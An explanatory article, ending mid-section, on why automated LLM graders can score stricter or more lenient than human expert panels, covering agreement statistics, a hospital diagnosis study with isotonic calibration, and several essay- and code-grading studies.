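# Calibrating an automated grader against a human expert panel: why a judge can be stricter than its human reference and how to correct for it

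## What it means for a judge to agree with experts

An automated grader, or judge, is a language model (sometimes a group of them) that scores work such as diagnoses, essays, legal answers or another model's output against written instructions. People use judges because experts are slow and expensive. The judge scores every piece, often thousands, while the expert panel, the human specialists whose scores serve as the reference, scores a few hundred. The pieces that both have scored form the overlap set. Researchers can compare the judge with the panel only on this set, and have to generalize from it to the remaining pieces.

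In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), a judge rated 4,500 outputs from nine models, and a human annotator rated 180 of them. One annotator is a small panel, but the result is common: the human's scores were higher on average than the judge's, and the gap was widest on the outputs the judge had rated lowest.

Strictness, called severity in older research on human examiners, is a rater's systematic tendency to score the same work lower than a stated reference does. Leniency is the opposite. The offset measures both as the judge's mean score minus the panel's mean score on the overlap set, so it is negative when the judge is stricter. Rank agreement is how closely two raters' orderings of the cases match, regardless of how high or low they score. Absolute agreement is how closely their scores for the same case match.

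A judge's strictness and accuracy can only be measured against a particular group of raters, so it matters which reference is stated. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts and only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The two groups valued different things. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so carelessness does not explain the low correlation, and the three experts together predicted those ratings no better than the judge did.

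### Five answers

Suppose a panel scores five answers 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, and a judge scores the same answers 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. The panel's mean is 3.6 and the judge's is 2.6, so the offset is −1. (One hospital study found a gap of about that size.) The panel and the judge rank the answers in the same order but never give an answer the same score. If the pass mark is 3, the panel passes four answers and the judge passes three.

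Whether this judge agrees with the panel depends entirely on which statistic one computes.

### Correlation leaves the level out

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Its calculation first subtracts each rater's mean from that rater's scores, which removes any constant offset between the raters. In the example, this leaves 1.4, 0.4, 0.4, −0.6 and −1.6 for both the panel and the judge, so r is 1. The Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to the ranks of the scores. It is also 1, and would stay at 1 under any change to the judge's scores that kept their order and ties.

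Two methods can correlate strongly and still disagree, as Bland and Altman (1986) showed in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. They compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Across 17 people, the readings had a correlation of 0.94, but by their estimate one meter could read 80 litres a minute below the other or 76 above it, which is too much for clinical use. The average difference was only about 2 litres a minute, so the problem there was scatter rather than a consistent offset, but correlation can hide either. They also pointed out that r is 1 for points along any straight line, while two methods agree only if the points lie on the line where both readings are equal. Skinfold calipers that read exactly half the true thickness would correlate perfectly with accurate ones.

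Some recent papers still describe correlation as agreement. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, describes its scores as in strong agreement with expert assessments of 72 reports. Its evidence at the report level is Spearman rank correlations of 0.777 to 0.833. These are decent evidence that the judge ranks the reports in a similar order to the experts, but they don't show whether it scores them higher or lower than the experts do. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies in which the correlation between judge and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, and cautioned that correlation and agreement should be interpreted separately.

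Judges can correlate about equally well with human scores and still differ widely in strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judges score 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and compared the results with scores from human correctors on public essay-practice platforms. All twelve correlations fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the offsets ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 points below. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same correlation, 0.53, though one scored 40 points low and the other 189.

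### Statistics that an offset does lower

Cohen's kappa counts exact matches and then makes an allowance for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of matches expected if each rater kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. In the example, the panel gives a 4 to two answers in five and the judge gives a 4 to one in five, so the chance that both give a 4 is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The 3s add another 0.08 and the 2s add 0.04, for a total of 0.20. Observed agreement is zero, so kappa is (0 − 0.20) / 0.80 = −0.25, which is worse than chance.

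That result is harsh on a judge that put every answer in the right order, because plain kappa gives no credit for near misses. Kappa's correction for chance agreement is still useful. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, the true verdict is negative in 90% of cases, so a judge that rejects everything is right 90% of the time but has a kappa of zero. For a similar reason, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation only as a first screen, then checks whether a judge's kappa with human raters is close to the average kappa between the humans, which was 0.801.

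The usual measure of agreement for graded scores is quadratically weighted kappa. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap under random pairing)

Every gap in the example is one point, so the top of the fraction is 1. Pairing each panel score with each judge score gives 25 combinations, with an average squared gap of 3.08. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/3.08, or 0.68.

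The intraclass correlation gets to nearly the same place by another road. It divides the variation in the scores into real differences between cases, differences in level between raters, and noise. The version for absolute agreement is

ICC = case variance / (case variance + rater variance + noise variance)

With the example's numbers, the coefficient is 1.3 / (1.3 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.72. It differs slightly from weighted kappa because estimating a variance from five cases means dividing by four instead of five, and the difference shrinks as the overlap set grows. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this coefficient in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* to compare individual models with the mean score of twelve human annotators, because Pearson correlation is unaffected by a shift in level.

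The intraclass correlation also has a consistency version, which leaves the rater variance out of the denominator and equals 1 in the example. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both versions, since a consistency value well above the absolute one points to a systematic difference between raters. A similar comparison can rule out an offset as the main cause of low agreement. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judges scored the same 200 samples for each metric. On one metric, Krippendorff's alpha, another coefficient of absolute agreement, was only 0.42. The rank correlations were almost as low as the alphas, so the judges disagreed about the order of the samples, and shifting any judge's scores up or down would not have fixed that.

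How much an offset lowers weighted kappa also depends on which cases are in the overlap set. Suppose a panel scores five answers 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, and a judge again scores each one point lower. The judge is as strict as before, but weighted kappa drops from 0.68 to 0.32 because the scores vary less from answer to answer, which makes the one-point gap larger relative to that variation.

| Statistic | Judge one point lower | Judge one point higher | One point lower, answers more alike |
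|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.32 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Offset | −1 | +1 | −1 |

### Direction needs a signed number

The "one point higher" column comes from swapping the two raters' scores, which makes the judge the more generous rater. The swap changes the offset but none of the coefficients.

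The same thing happens with yes-or-no criteria. In another example from Rao and Callison-Burch, a judge rules on 100 criteria, wrongly marking 20 as met and 10 as unmet, and its kappa is 0.40. Swapping the two error counts turns this lenient judge into a strict one but leaves kappa at 0.40. They recommend publishing the count of each kind of error because "judge strictness or leniency is often the most actionable diagnosis".

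A low weighted kappa is not a reliable sign of strictness, because weighted kappa depends on both how strictly a judge scores and how well it ranks the essays. In Sunkavalli's data, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 23 points below the human reference and had a weighted kappa of 0.33. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 127 points below the reference but had a higher weighted kappa, 0.36, because it ranked the essays more accurately.

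Agreement results therefore need to include the offset as a separate figure, with its sign. Some essay-scoring researchers already do this. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) lists a standardised mean difference, which is the gap in means relative to the spread of the scores, beside weighted kappa and exact agreement. The average absolute error is useful too. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small judges, both lenient. Llama-3-8B scored 23.04 points above the human raters on average, with an average absolute error of 27.71, so most of its error came from the offset. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 9.54 and 18.64. More of its errors were too low, which cancelled some of the high ones in the average, and a simple shift would not remove errors in both directions.

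### Three things called calibration

Calibration here means fitting a rule on the overlap set that turns judge scores into estimates of panel scores. For the five answers, the rule corrects the offset by adding one point, though other corrections can be more elaborate. The judge's original score is the raw score, and the rule produces the calibrated score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses "calibration" in this sense for the human-labelled cases used to correct a judge's bias. Bland and Altman would fairly have objected, because they reserved the word for checking an instrument against known quantities, and an expert panel's scores are not known quantities. A calibrated score estimates what the panel would have said, and the panel may be wrong.

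In machine learning, "calibration" more often concerns confidence. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. This differs from calibrating a judge's scores against a panel's, because a judge could accurately predict how often its score will match the panel's and still score lower than the panel whenever the two differ.

Calibrating a judge can also mean putting sample gradings in its prompt, much as an exam board shows new examiners marked scripts before they start. This changes the scores the judge produces, whereas fitting a rule adjusts the scores afterwards. A team can do both, as long as it fits the rule to scores the judge produced with its final prompt.

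### When the level matters

The clearest case is a pass mark, where a judge with a constant strictness offset can keep a high correlation with experts and still fail people the experts would pass. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, tests agreement at the pass mark separately with Cohen's kappa. Sunkavalli found that, with a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under the human reference but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. On a set of English essays with two trained human raters, that share was 66% for a typical judge and 4% when one of the trained humans took the judge's place.

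Safety thresholds work the same way. If a developer releases a model only when its answers average at least 4 out of 5 on a safety rubric, a judge that is one point too strict would block a model that the experts would have cleared. A judge that is one point too lenient is worse, because it would clear a model that the experts would have blocked, and a high correlation with the experts' scores would not reveal the error.

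Comparisons with human work are easy to get wrong without noticing. If a panel has scored doctors' answers and a judge has scored a model's answers, the difference between the two averages depends on both how good the answers are and how strict the raters are. If the judge scores one point lower than the panel would, the model's answers could look a point worse than equally good answers from doctors.

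Order alone may be enough when the task is to pick the best of ten drafts or to rank competing systems. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes a similar distinction for human raters: differences in level matter little for choosing the highest and lowest items, but a good deal for choosing items above a preset score. But this assumes that the judge is equally strict with everything it ranks. Suppose the panel gives one system an average of 4.0 and another 3.6. A judge that scores the first system a full point lower than the panel does, and the second only 0.4 lower, will report 3.0 and 3.2 and rank the second system above the first.

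## A hospital study in which the judges scored a point lower

*Multimodal large language models versus physicians for real-world inpatient diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) reports VALID, an evaluation of AI diagnoses at a large public hospital in South Africa. The researchers collected 539 inpatient cases with their scans, radiology reports, laboratory results and clinical notes. They compared diagnoses from ten AI models with the hospital's routine ward diagnoses, using 300 cases for which expert panels had worked out a reference diagnosis.

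The models returned 2,734 diagnoses for those 300 cases, and each diagnosis needed scores on several scales. The researchers put the cost of a panel at about $40 a case and considered it infeasible to have specialists score everything. Instead, they used the average score from three judges: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. A companion paper, *Can LLMs Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning as well as Expert Panels?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), compared the judges' scores with the panels'.

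The three judges were also among the ten models under evaluation, so they could have favoured models from their own makers. Rouillard and colleagues found that the judges scored those models' diagnoses at most 0.04 points higher on average, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked last of the ten.

### How the researchers chose the cases

Each panel of two specialist physicians read the full record and wrote a reference diagnosis, its reasoning, and a differential diagnosis (the conditions a doctor should have considered at admission).

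The 300 cases are not a random sample, because the researchers picked 161 of them for disagreement between the AI models and the ward. They call the other 139 the balanced set. To find the 161, they had the judges score the models' diagnoses as if the ward's diagnosis were correct, then sent the cases in which every model did badly on patient safety to a panel.

This was a good way to find doubtful ward diagnoses. The panels disagreed with the ward on 137 of the 300 cases, and the lower the judges' safety scores, the more likely a panel was to disagree. Sorting cases this way requires only rank agreement.

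It does mean that more than half of the cases later used for calibration were disputed, and the disputed cases were harder. The judges' raw scores for the AI models averaged 3.20 out of 5 on the balanced set and 3.01 on the disputed set. For the ward, they averaged 2.63 and 2.39.

### What each rater saw

Panels and judges used the same four scales, each running from 1 to 5:

- Diagnosis: how well the main and secondary diagnoses match the panel's.
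- Differential diagnosis: how well the list of possible conditions matches the panel's, with marks off for omissions and extras.
- Clinical reasoning: how far the explanation, and the findings it relies on, match the panel's.
- Patient safety: how much harm to expect if doctors acted on this diagnosis instead of the panel's. A score of 1 means critical harm is likely, and 5 means the risk is minimal.

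The study's main summary score weights diagnosis and safety at 40% each and the differential at 20%. It leaves out reasoning because the ward doctors' reasoning was not on record.

For each of the 300 cases, the panel scored the output of one AI model, chosen at random. The panels also scored 30 ward diagnoses, which brings the overlap set to 330.

Each panel had read the patient's whole record and compared the output with a diagnosis it had written itself. The judges had only the output and the reference diagnosis. A panel could therefore recognise when an unexpected diagnosis still fitted the patient, but the judges lacked the information to do so.

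The two papers differ on whether the judges also saw the panel's written reasoning. According to the main study, they did not, but Rouillard and colleagues report that they did. The second account fits the reasoning scale better, since a judge can hardly score a match with reasoning it has not seen.

A second group of physicians, the re-score panel, independently scored 30 of the outputs that the first panels had scored. These physicians worked under conditions close to the judges' and had not written the reference diagnoses, so their scores give some idea of how far human experts in roughly the judges' position depart from the original scores.

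### The judges ranked well and scored low

The table compares both sets of raters with the original panels. Offsets follow the convention used so far, in which a negative number means stricter than the panel. (Rouillard and colleagues subtract the other way round.)

| Scale | Spearman correlation, judges | Spearman correlation, re-score panel | Weighted kappa, judges | Weighted kappa, re-score panel | Offset, judges | Offset, re-score panel |
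|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 | −0.89 | −0.40 |
| Differential | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 | −1.27 | −0.37 |
| Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 | −1.00 | −0.67 |
| Safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 | −0.93 | −0.10 |

On all four scales, the judges' rankings of the outputs were closer to the original panels' rankings than the re-score panel's were. The re-score panel's figures are very uncertain, though, because they come from only 30 cases. On the differential, the 95% interval for its Spearman correlation runs from about −0.25 to 0.49.

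Rouillard and colleagues therefore also compared the judges and the second human panel on the same 30 cases, using 1,000 random resamples. The judges had the higher rank correlation in 76% of the resamples for diagnosis, 86% for the differential, 90% for safety and nearly all for reasoning. This is fairly good evidence that the judges ranked at least as well as a second human panel. It doesn't establish that they ranked very well in absolute terms, since the second panel's own correlations were low.

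The judges' lead is much smaller on weighted kappa, and for diagnosis they came out ahead in only 39% of the resamples. This is roughly what one would expect from raters who rank well but score low, because a large offset lowers kappa, as in the five-answer example. The individual judges fit the same pattern. Their rank correlations on the diagnosis scale were nearly identical (0.64 to 0.65), but o3 had the highest kappa, at 0.54, compared with 0.49 for Gemini and 0.48 for Opus. It was also the least strict, scoring 0.72 points below the panel, while the other two scored 0.94 and about 1.0 points below.

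Averaged over the four scales, the judges scored 1.02 points below the panels. That gap is more than twice the most that any of the seven models compared gained from readable radiology reports. The researchers had first given the models reports at too low a resolution to read. When they reran every case with readable reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, with its average rising by 0.37 points.

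Random variation probably doesn't explain the judges' lower scores. When Rouillard and colleagues had each judge score the same three diagnoses 30 times, the average standard deviations were between 0.10 and 0.54, depending on the judge and scale. But this variation mostly cancels out over 330 outputs, and the 95% intervals around the judges' offsets extend only about 0.15 points either way.

The re-score panel was also stricter than the original panels, by 0.39 points on average, though with so few cases only its offset on reasoning is clearly different from zero. This hints that part of the one-point gap may come from the original panels, or from scoring a case the rater has not worked through, and would appear with human raters as well. These explanations can't account for the whole gap, because on the same 30 cases the judges' offset was larger than the re-score panel's by 0.50 points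 on safety, 1.04 on the differential, and amounts in between on the other two scales.

All three judges date from 2025. These offsets were measured on those versions, with that prompt and against those panels, so a team using a newer model would have to measure the offset again.

### Fitting the correction

The researchers calibrated the judges with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from judge scores to panel scores that never falls as the judge score rises. They fitted a separate curve for each judge on each scale, twelve in all, then averaged the three judges' calibrated scores. They also tried calibrating the judges' average directly, which made no significant difference.

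The researchers tested the curves with five-fold cross-validation. They split the 330 scores into five parts, fitted the curves on four, checked the result on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used as the test. The curves barely changed from one round to the next. For the final results, they refitted the curves on all 330 scores.

Calibration brought every offset to zero because the method forces the average error to zero on the data it fits. The typical error on a single output is therefore more informative. The next table gives it as the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between the judges' score and the panel's.

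| Typical error | Diagnosis | Differential | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 1.37 | 1.72 | 1.51 | 1.67 |
| Raw scores plus a constant | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.39 |
| Calibrated scores | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.33 |

The middle row is calculated from the paper's figures and does not appear in the paper itself. The average squared error is the square of the offset plus the scatter around it, so subtracting the squared offset leaves the error that would remain after adding the missing points back to every score. Most of the improvement comes from that shift. The curves' more flexible shape improves the error by a further 0.02 to 0.08 points, and even this gain may be slightly overstated, because Rouillard and colleagues don't state whether they measured the calibrated errors on cases that weren't used to fit the curves.

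An error of one point or more is still large on a five-point scale. Calibration made the judges' average scores comparable with the panels', but the calibrated score for one patient's diagnosis remains a rough estimate of the panel's score.

Agreement also improved. The judges' weighted kappa rose from 0.44 to 0.54 for diagnosis, from 0.22 to 0.39 for the differential and from 0.40 to 0.50 for reasoning, but did not change significantly for safety. As expected, their rank correlations hardly changed.

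Rouillard and colleagues conclude that the calibrated judges match or outperform the re-score panel. The evidence supports this reasonably well for typical error, since even the judges' raw scores had a smaller error than the re-score panel's in most resamples of the shared 30 cases. The comparison of offsets means less, because the researchers corrected only the judges' scores towards the original panels' scores. A similar correction would have removed the re-score panel's offset too.

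### What calibration did to the results

The researchers then applied the curves to the full set of diagnoses. These are some of the summary scores before and after:

| Source of the diagnoses | Raw score | Calibrated score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.35 | 4.01 | +0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.24 | 3.96 | +0.72 |
| Grok 4.1 | 2.93 | 3.80 | +0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.87 | 3.76 | +0.89 |
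| Hospital ward | 2.50 | 3.57 | +1.07 |

Calibration did not change the order, and every AI model still scored higher than the ward's routine care. But it raised the lowest scores the most, so the gap between GPT-5.1, the best model, and routine care fell from 0.85 points to 0.44.

The study also reports that the spread from best to worst was 29% before calibration and 13% after. Those percentages are consistent with the difference between GPT-5.1's score and the ward's score on the disputed cases, divided by GPT-5.1's score.

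Missing answers do not explain the change. The Claude models returned a diagnosis for only about 65% of cases, mostly because of a limit on the number of images. On the 195 cases that every model answered, GPT-5.1's lead over the ward shrank similarly, from 0.82 to 0.42.

The researchers attribute the narrowing to the scale's maximum of 5. Calibration raises all the scores, so outputs that already score highly have less room to rise. The loose match between judges and panels is probably another cause. The curve gives each output roughly the average panel score of outputs that the judge scored similarly, and when the judge's scores predict the panel's only moderately well, those averages lie close together. This can put two groups closer together than the panels would have.

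So 0.44 is an estimate of the gap the panels would have found, and it could be too small. The panels scored only 30 ward diagnoses. They scored nothing by GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Grok 4.1, four of the ten models in the final comparison. The study ran for a year, and many of the outputs the panels scored came from older models such as GPT-4o Mini. Using the same curves for GPT-5.1 assumes that the judges were as strict with its answers as with the earlier ones, which can't be tested with the overlap set.

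The finding that the AI models did better than the ward is better supported than the size of their lead. The same judges scored both, so an equal offset would cancel out. Bassett and colleagues also counted wins case by case, and the models beat the ward diagnosis in 60% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. These counts depend mainly on which diagnosis scored higher, and much less on the level of the scores.

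### Severe safety risks nearly vanish

Calibration changed the count of dangerous diagnoses most. The researchers counted a diagnosis as a severe safety risk if its raw score was below 2. This cutoff applies to the safety score in the study's text but to the summary score in its table caption. By that count, 65 of the ward's 300 diagnoses (22%) were severe risks, compared with 29 of GPT-5.1's 288 (10%).

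For the calibrated scores they raised the cutoff to 2.5. The ward then had 5 severe risks and GPT-5.1 had 1.

The diagnoses were no safer than before, but their scores had gone up by about a point and the cutoff by only half a point, so a diagnosis now had to be worse to fall below the cutoff. The paper acknowledges this and compares the new cutoff to about 1.5 on the raw scale.

Calibrated scores tend to avoid the extremes, so moving the cutoff by a full point would have fixed only part of the problem. Suppose the judges give three diagnoses the same score, and the panel gives them 1, 3 and 5. Calibration would assign a 3 to all of them, and the diagnosis the panel scored 1, which it thought could kill the patient, would no longer be counted as very low. The average calibrated score can therefore be accurate even when the number of very low scores is far too small.

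The low counts also make comparisons unreliable. On the raw scores, Claude Opus 4.1 had a lower share of severe risks than the ward, 18% against 22%. After calibration its share was slightly higher, at 4 of 195 diagnoses against the ward's 5 of 300. One or two diagnoses either way would reverse that difference, so it is not evidence that Opus was more dangerous. A hospital deciding whether a model is safe enough would get very different answers from the raw and calibrated figures, and neither measures how many patients would have come to harm.

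### Twenty disputed cases

Up to this point, the study had treated the panels' diagnoses as correct. To test that assumption, its most senior physicians rediagnosed 20 cases, chosen from those in which the AI models had scored worst against the panel's diagnosis. The judges then scored everyone, including the original panels, against the new diagnoses.

The panels averaged 2.57 on the raw summary score. Nine of the ten models scored higher, led by GPT-5.1 at 3.29, and only Grok 4.1 scored lower, at 2.48. The ward averaged 2.25. With 20 cases, most of these differences are uncertain, but the estimated probability of a real advantage over the panels was above 97% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the version of the study submitted to a journal in August 2026, Bassett and colleagues report a 97% probability for a combination of three leading models.

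These 20 cases are not evidence that the models diagnose better than specialist panels in general. Nearly every model can score badly against a panel's diagnosis either because the models are wrong or because the panel is, so choosing the cases with the worst scores selects for the panels' mistakes. The 20 cases could have looked the same even if the panels had been right in all of the other 280.

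The result does show that the reference diagnoses contain some errors, at least in the senior physicians' judgment. A judge that sees only the output and the reference will mark down a correct diagnosis whenever the reference is wrong. Calibration won't reliably correct this, because it adjusts the judges' scores towards those of the panel that made the mistake, and that panel may well have marked the correct diagnosis down too.

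## How often judges are stricter, and how often more lenient

The judges in the hospital study scored about a point below the panels, but some studies have found judges that score well above human experts. In others, the same judge was strict or lenient depending on the task, the instructions or the quality of the work.

In Sunkavalli's essay study, all the judges scored the same essays with the same instructions, so differences between their offsets come from the judges themselves.

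### Twelve judges on the same essays

Sunkavalli gave the twelve judges 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were Brazilian practice essays for the ENEM, the national secondary-school exam. The other 1,400 were English essays written for four tasks in ASAP, a public collection from a 2012 essay-scoring competition. Each judge scored each essay three times. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting any scores, so the main result was not picked afterwards from many possible analyses.

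The table gives the offsets as percentages of the scoring range. Claude Sonnet 4 has no English results because it became unavailable during the study.

| Judge | Brazilian essays | English essays, average of four tasks | English task where it was least strict | English task where it was strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | −19.1 | −4.3 | −27.5 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −2.3 | −11.6 | −4.4 | −27.8 |
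| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.0 | −21.1 | −8.2 | −38.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | −5.5 | −16.0 | −1.1 | −31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.6 | −21.7 | −13.4 | −35.8 |
| Nova Pro | −6.3 | −16.7 | −3.5 | −23.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −10.1 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.7 | −17.2 | −7.9 | −30.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.7 | −31.4 | −24.5 | −42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.7 | −17.8 | −7.4 | −31.7 |
| Nova Lite | −14.8 | −21.9 | −9.5 | −30.6 |
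| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −18.9 | −18.4 | −6.4 | −27.9 |

On the Brazilian essays, eleven of the twelve judges were stricter than the human reference, although Nova 2 Lite's offset was below the threshold Sunkavalli had set in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest, and only Llama 3.3 was more lenient than the reference. The judges' correlations with the human scores were similar and did not reveal these differences.

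On the English essays, every judge was stricter than the human raters on every task. Two trained raters scored each essay, and their averages differed by 1% of the range or less. The judges averaged between 12% and 31% below the human raters. On the first task, which uses a scale from 1 to 6, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about two points lower than the human raters.

The dataset contains no information about who the Brazilian correctors were or how the practice websites checked their scores. If these correctors scored 60 points out of 1,000 higher than a trained panel would, four of the eleven strict judges would be lenient relative to that panel. The 219-point gap between the most lenient and the strictest judge would stay the same, since it doesn't depend on the reference.

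The English essays have a much better reference, but how the judges ranked against each other depended on the wording of the instructions. Sunkavalli reworded the scoring instructions and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when every pair of judges keeps its order and 0 when half the pairs swap. In Portuguese, tau was 0.89, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. In English, it was 0.56, or about 78% of pairs, which was below the minimum of 0.8 that Sunkavalli had set. The English results are therefore good evidence that these judges were strict under the original instructions, but weak evidence about which judge is the strictest.

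The judges also had to return only scores, without writing out their reasoning first. Sunkavalli notes that judges that reason before scoring may behave differently.

Strictness did not carry over well from one task to another. Llama 3.3, the only lenient judge on the Brazilian essays, scored 19% below the human raters on the English ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from the strictest judge to the middle of the group. Qwen3 32B nearly matched the human raters on one English task and scored 32% below them on another. Calling a model a strict judge therefore means little without naming the task. The version matters too, since all five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted the scores.

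### A strict result from a programming course

Strict judges also appear where the answers are short and technical. In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) had three small OpenAI models grade 46 graduate students' answers to 130 coding exercises and open questions in an introductory programming course. Graders started from full marks and subtracted points for faults listed in a rubric, giving each answer a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

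Four of the researchers graded the answers independently, and the score most of them gave was the reference. When human scores tied, Korthals and colleagues measured a judge's error from the nearest tied score, which if anything makes the judges look less biased than they were.

When each model graded an answer once, it scored students substantially too low across assignments. Taking the most common of 20 repeated scores reduced the problem but did not remove it. One plausible reason it helped is that the maximum score is 1, so a random error on a perfect answer can only lower its score, and taking the most common score removes many such errors. The remaining strictness was systematic, so more repetition would probably not remove it.

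The consistency of the errors matters more here than their size. A course grade adds up dozens of answers, so small deductions in the same direction can noticeably lower a student's grade.

When Korthals and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-5 and two other models, the main findings held, but the results suggested that large reasoning models such as GPT-5 might be able to grade without human review.

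### Judges that accept too much

A judge that only has to accept or reject a piece of work can be very lenient. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether their own and each other's feedback was valid. The models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

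The overall offset of such a judge depends on how much of the feedback is valid. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback. If half of the feedback is valid, the judge accepts 0.96 × 50 + 0.75 × 50, or about 86 of every 100 pieces, while a perfect judge would accept 50. If 90% is valid, it accepts about 94 instead of 90, so it looks only slightly lenient. Above 95%, it would look slightly strict, because it would wrongly reject more valid pieces than it wrongly accepts invalid ones.

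The strictest judge in the test was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share. If 90% of the feedback were valid, it would accept about 80% of the total at those rates. That is ten percentage points too low, while the typical judge's acceptance rate on the same work was four points too high.

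So an average can be falsely reassuring. If a tutoring system usually gives valid feedback, its developer would see a small offset and high accuracy even though the judge missed three-quarters of the errors.

### A higher average with a stricter safety test

Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues tested a decision aid that suggests treatments for children with arthritis. In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (2026), three paediatric rheumatologists and a judge, GPT-5, scored the aid's output for ten cases on a scale from 1 (unacceptable) to 3 (excellent).

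| Scale | Rheumatologists' average | Range across the three | Judge's average | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2.3 | 2.1 to 2.8 | 2.5 | +0.2 |
| Factual consistency | 1.7 | 1.6 to 1.9 | 1.8 | +0.1 |
| Treatment appropriateness | 1.8 | 1.6 to 2.0 | 2.3 | +0.5 |
| Acknowledging the patient's preferences | 2.4 | 2.1 to 2.6 | 2.8 | +0.4 |

The judge was more lenient on all four scales, but on the first two its average fell within the range of the three doctors. It scored higher than every doctor only on treatment appropriateness and patient preferences. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten cases.

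On safety, the judge gave higher scores than the rheumatologists on average, but it rated two of the ten outputs unacceptable because they lacked details on dosing and monitoring. The rheumatologists gave that rating only once in 30 safety scores. A clinic that blocked every output with an unacceptable safety score would therefore block a larger share if it used the judge's scores instead of the rheumatologists'.

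Barbaric and colleagues found that the judge's ratings followed treatment guidelines more closely, while the doctors also drew on experience and emerging evidence. Such a judge can be lenient with output that follows the guidelines and strict with output that departs from them.

### The same model on both sides of the human marks

ChatGPT was mostly lenient when marking first-year bioscience essays at a British university. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 essays of about 1,500 words. They tried four ways of giving each model the work, for eight combinations in all.

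The human marks averaged 66.1 out of 100. Seven of the eight combinations averaged 1.2 to 7.3 points higher, though the 1.2-point difference could easily be chance. The other combination, GPT-5.1 with only the rubric and the essay, averaged 3.6 points lower.

GPT-5.1 was also the most lenient, using the same rubric and essays, when it marked the essays one after another in a single chat. Its average rose to 7.3 points above the human marks, a swing of about 11 points from a change that many users would consider trivial. Kay and colleagues speculate that the model drifted upwards as it marked more essays in the same chat, but they did not test this.

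The offset also varied between criteria. GPT-4o scored the essays' content 16 points higher than the human markers did in one set-up, and their presentation 8 points lower in another. Showing the models examples of human marks, with or without the written feedback, gave modest and inconsistent improvements.

These opposite errors can cancel out. In *Judging the Judges*, an April 2026 conference paper on American school writing, a language model matched a human expert's overall severity but was more lenient on the development of ideas and stricter on the conventions of written language. A student with good ideas and poor spelling might get about the right total from this judge but misleading advice about what to work on.

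### Strict on strong work, lenient on weak work

Several studies have found that judges give middling scores to nearly everything. This narrowing of the spread, called range compression, makes a judge strict with the best work and lenient with the worst.

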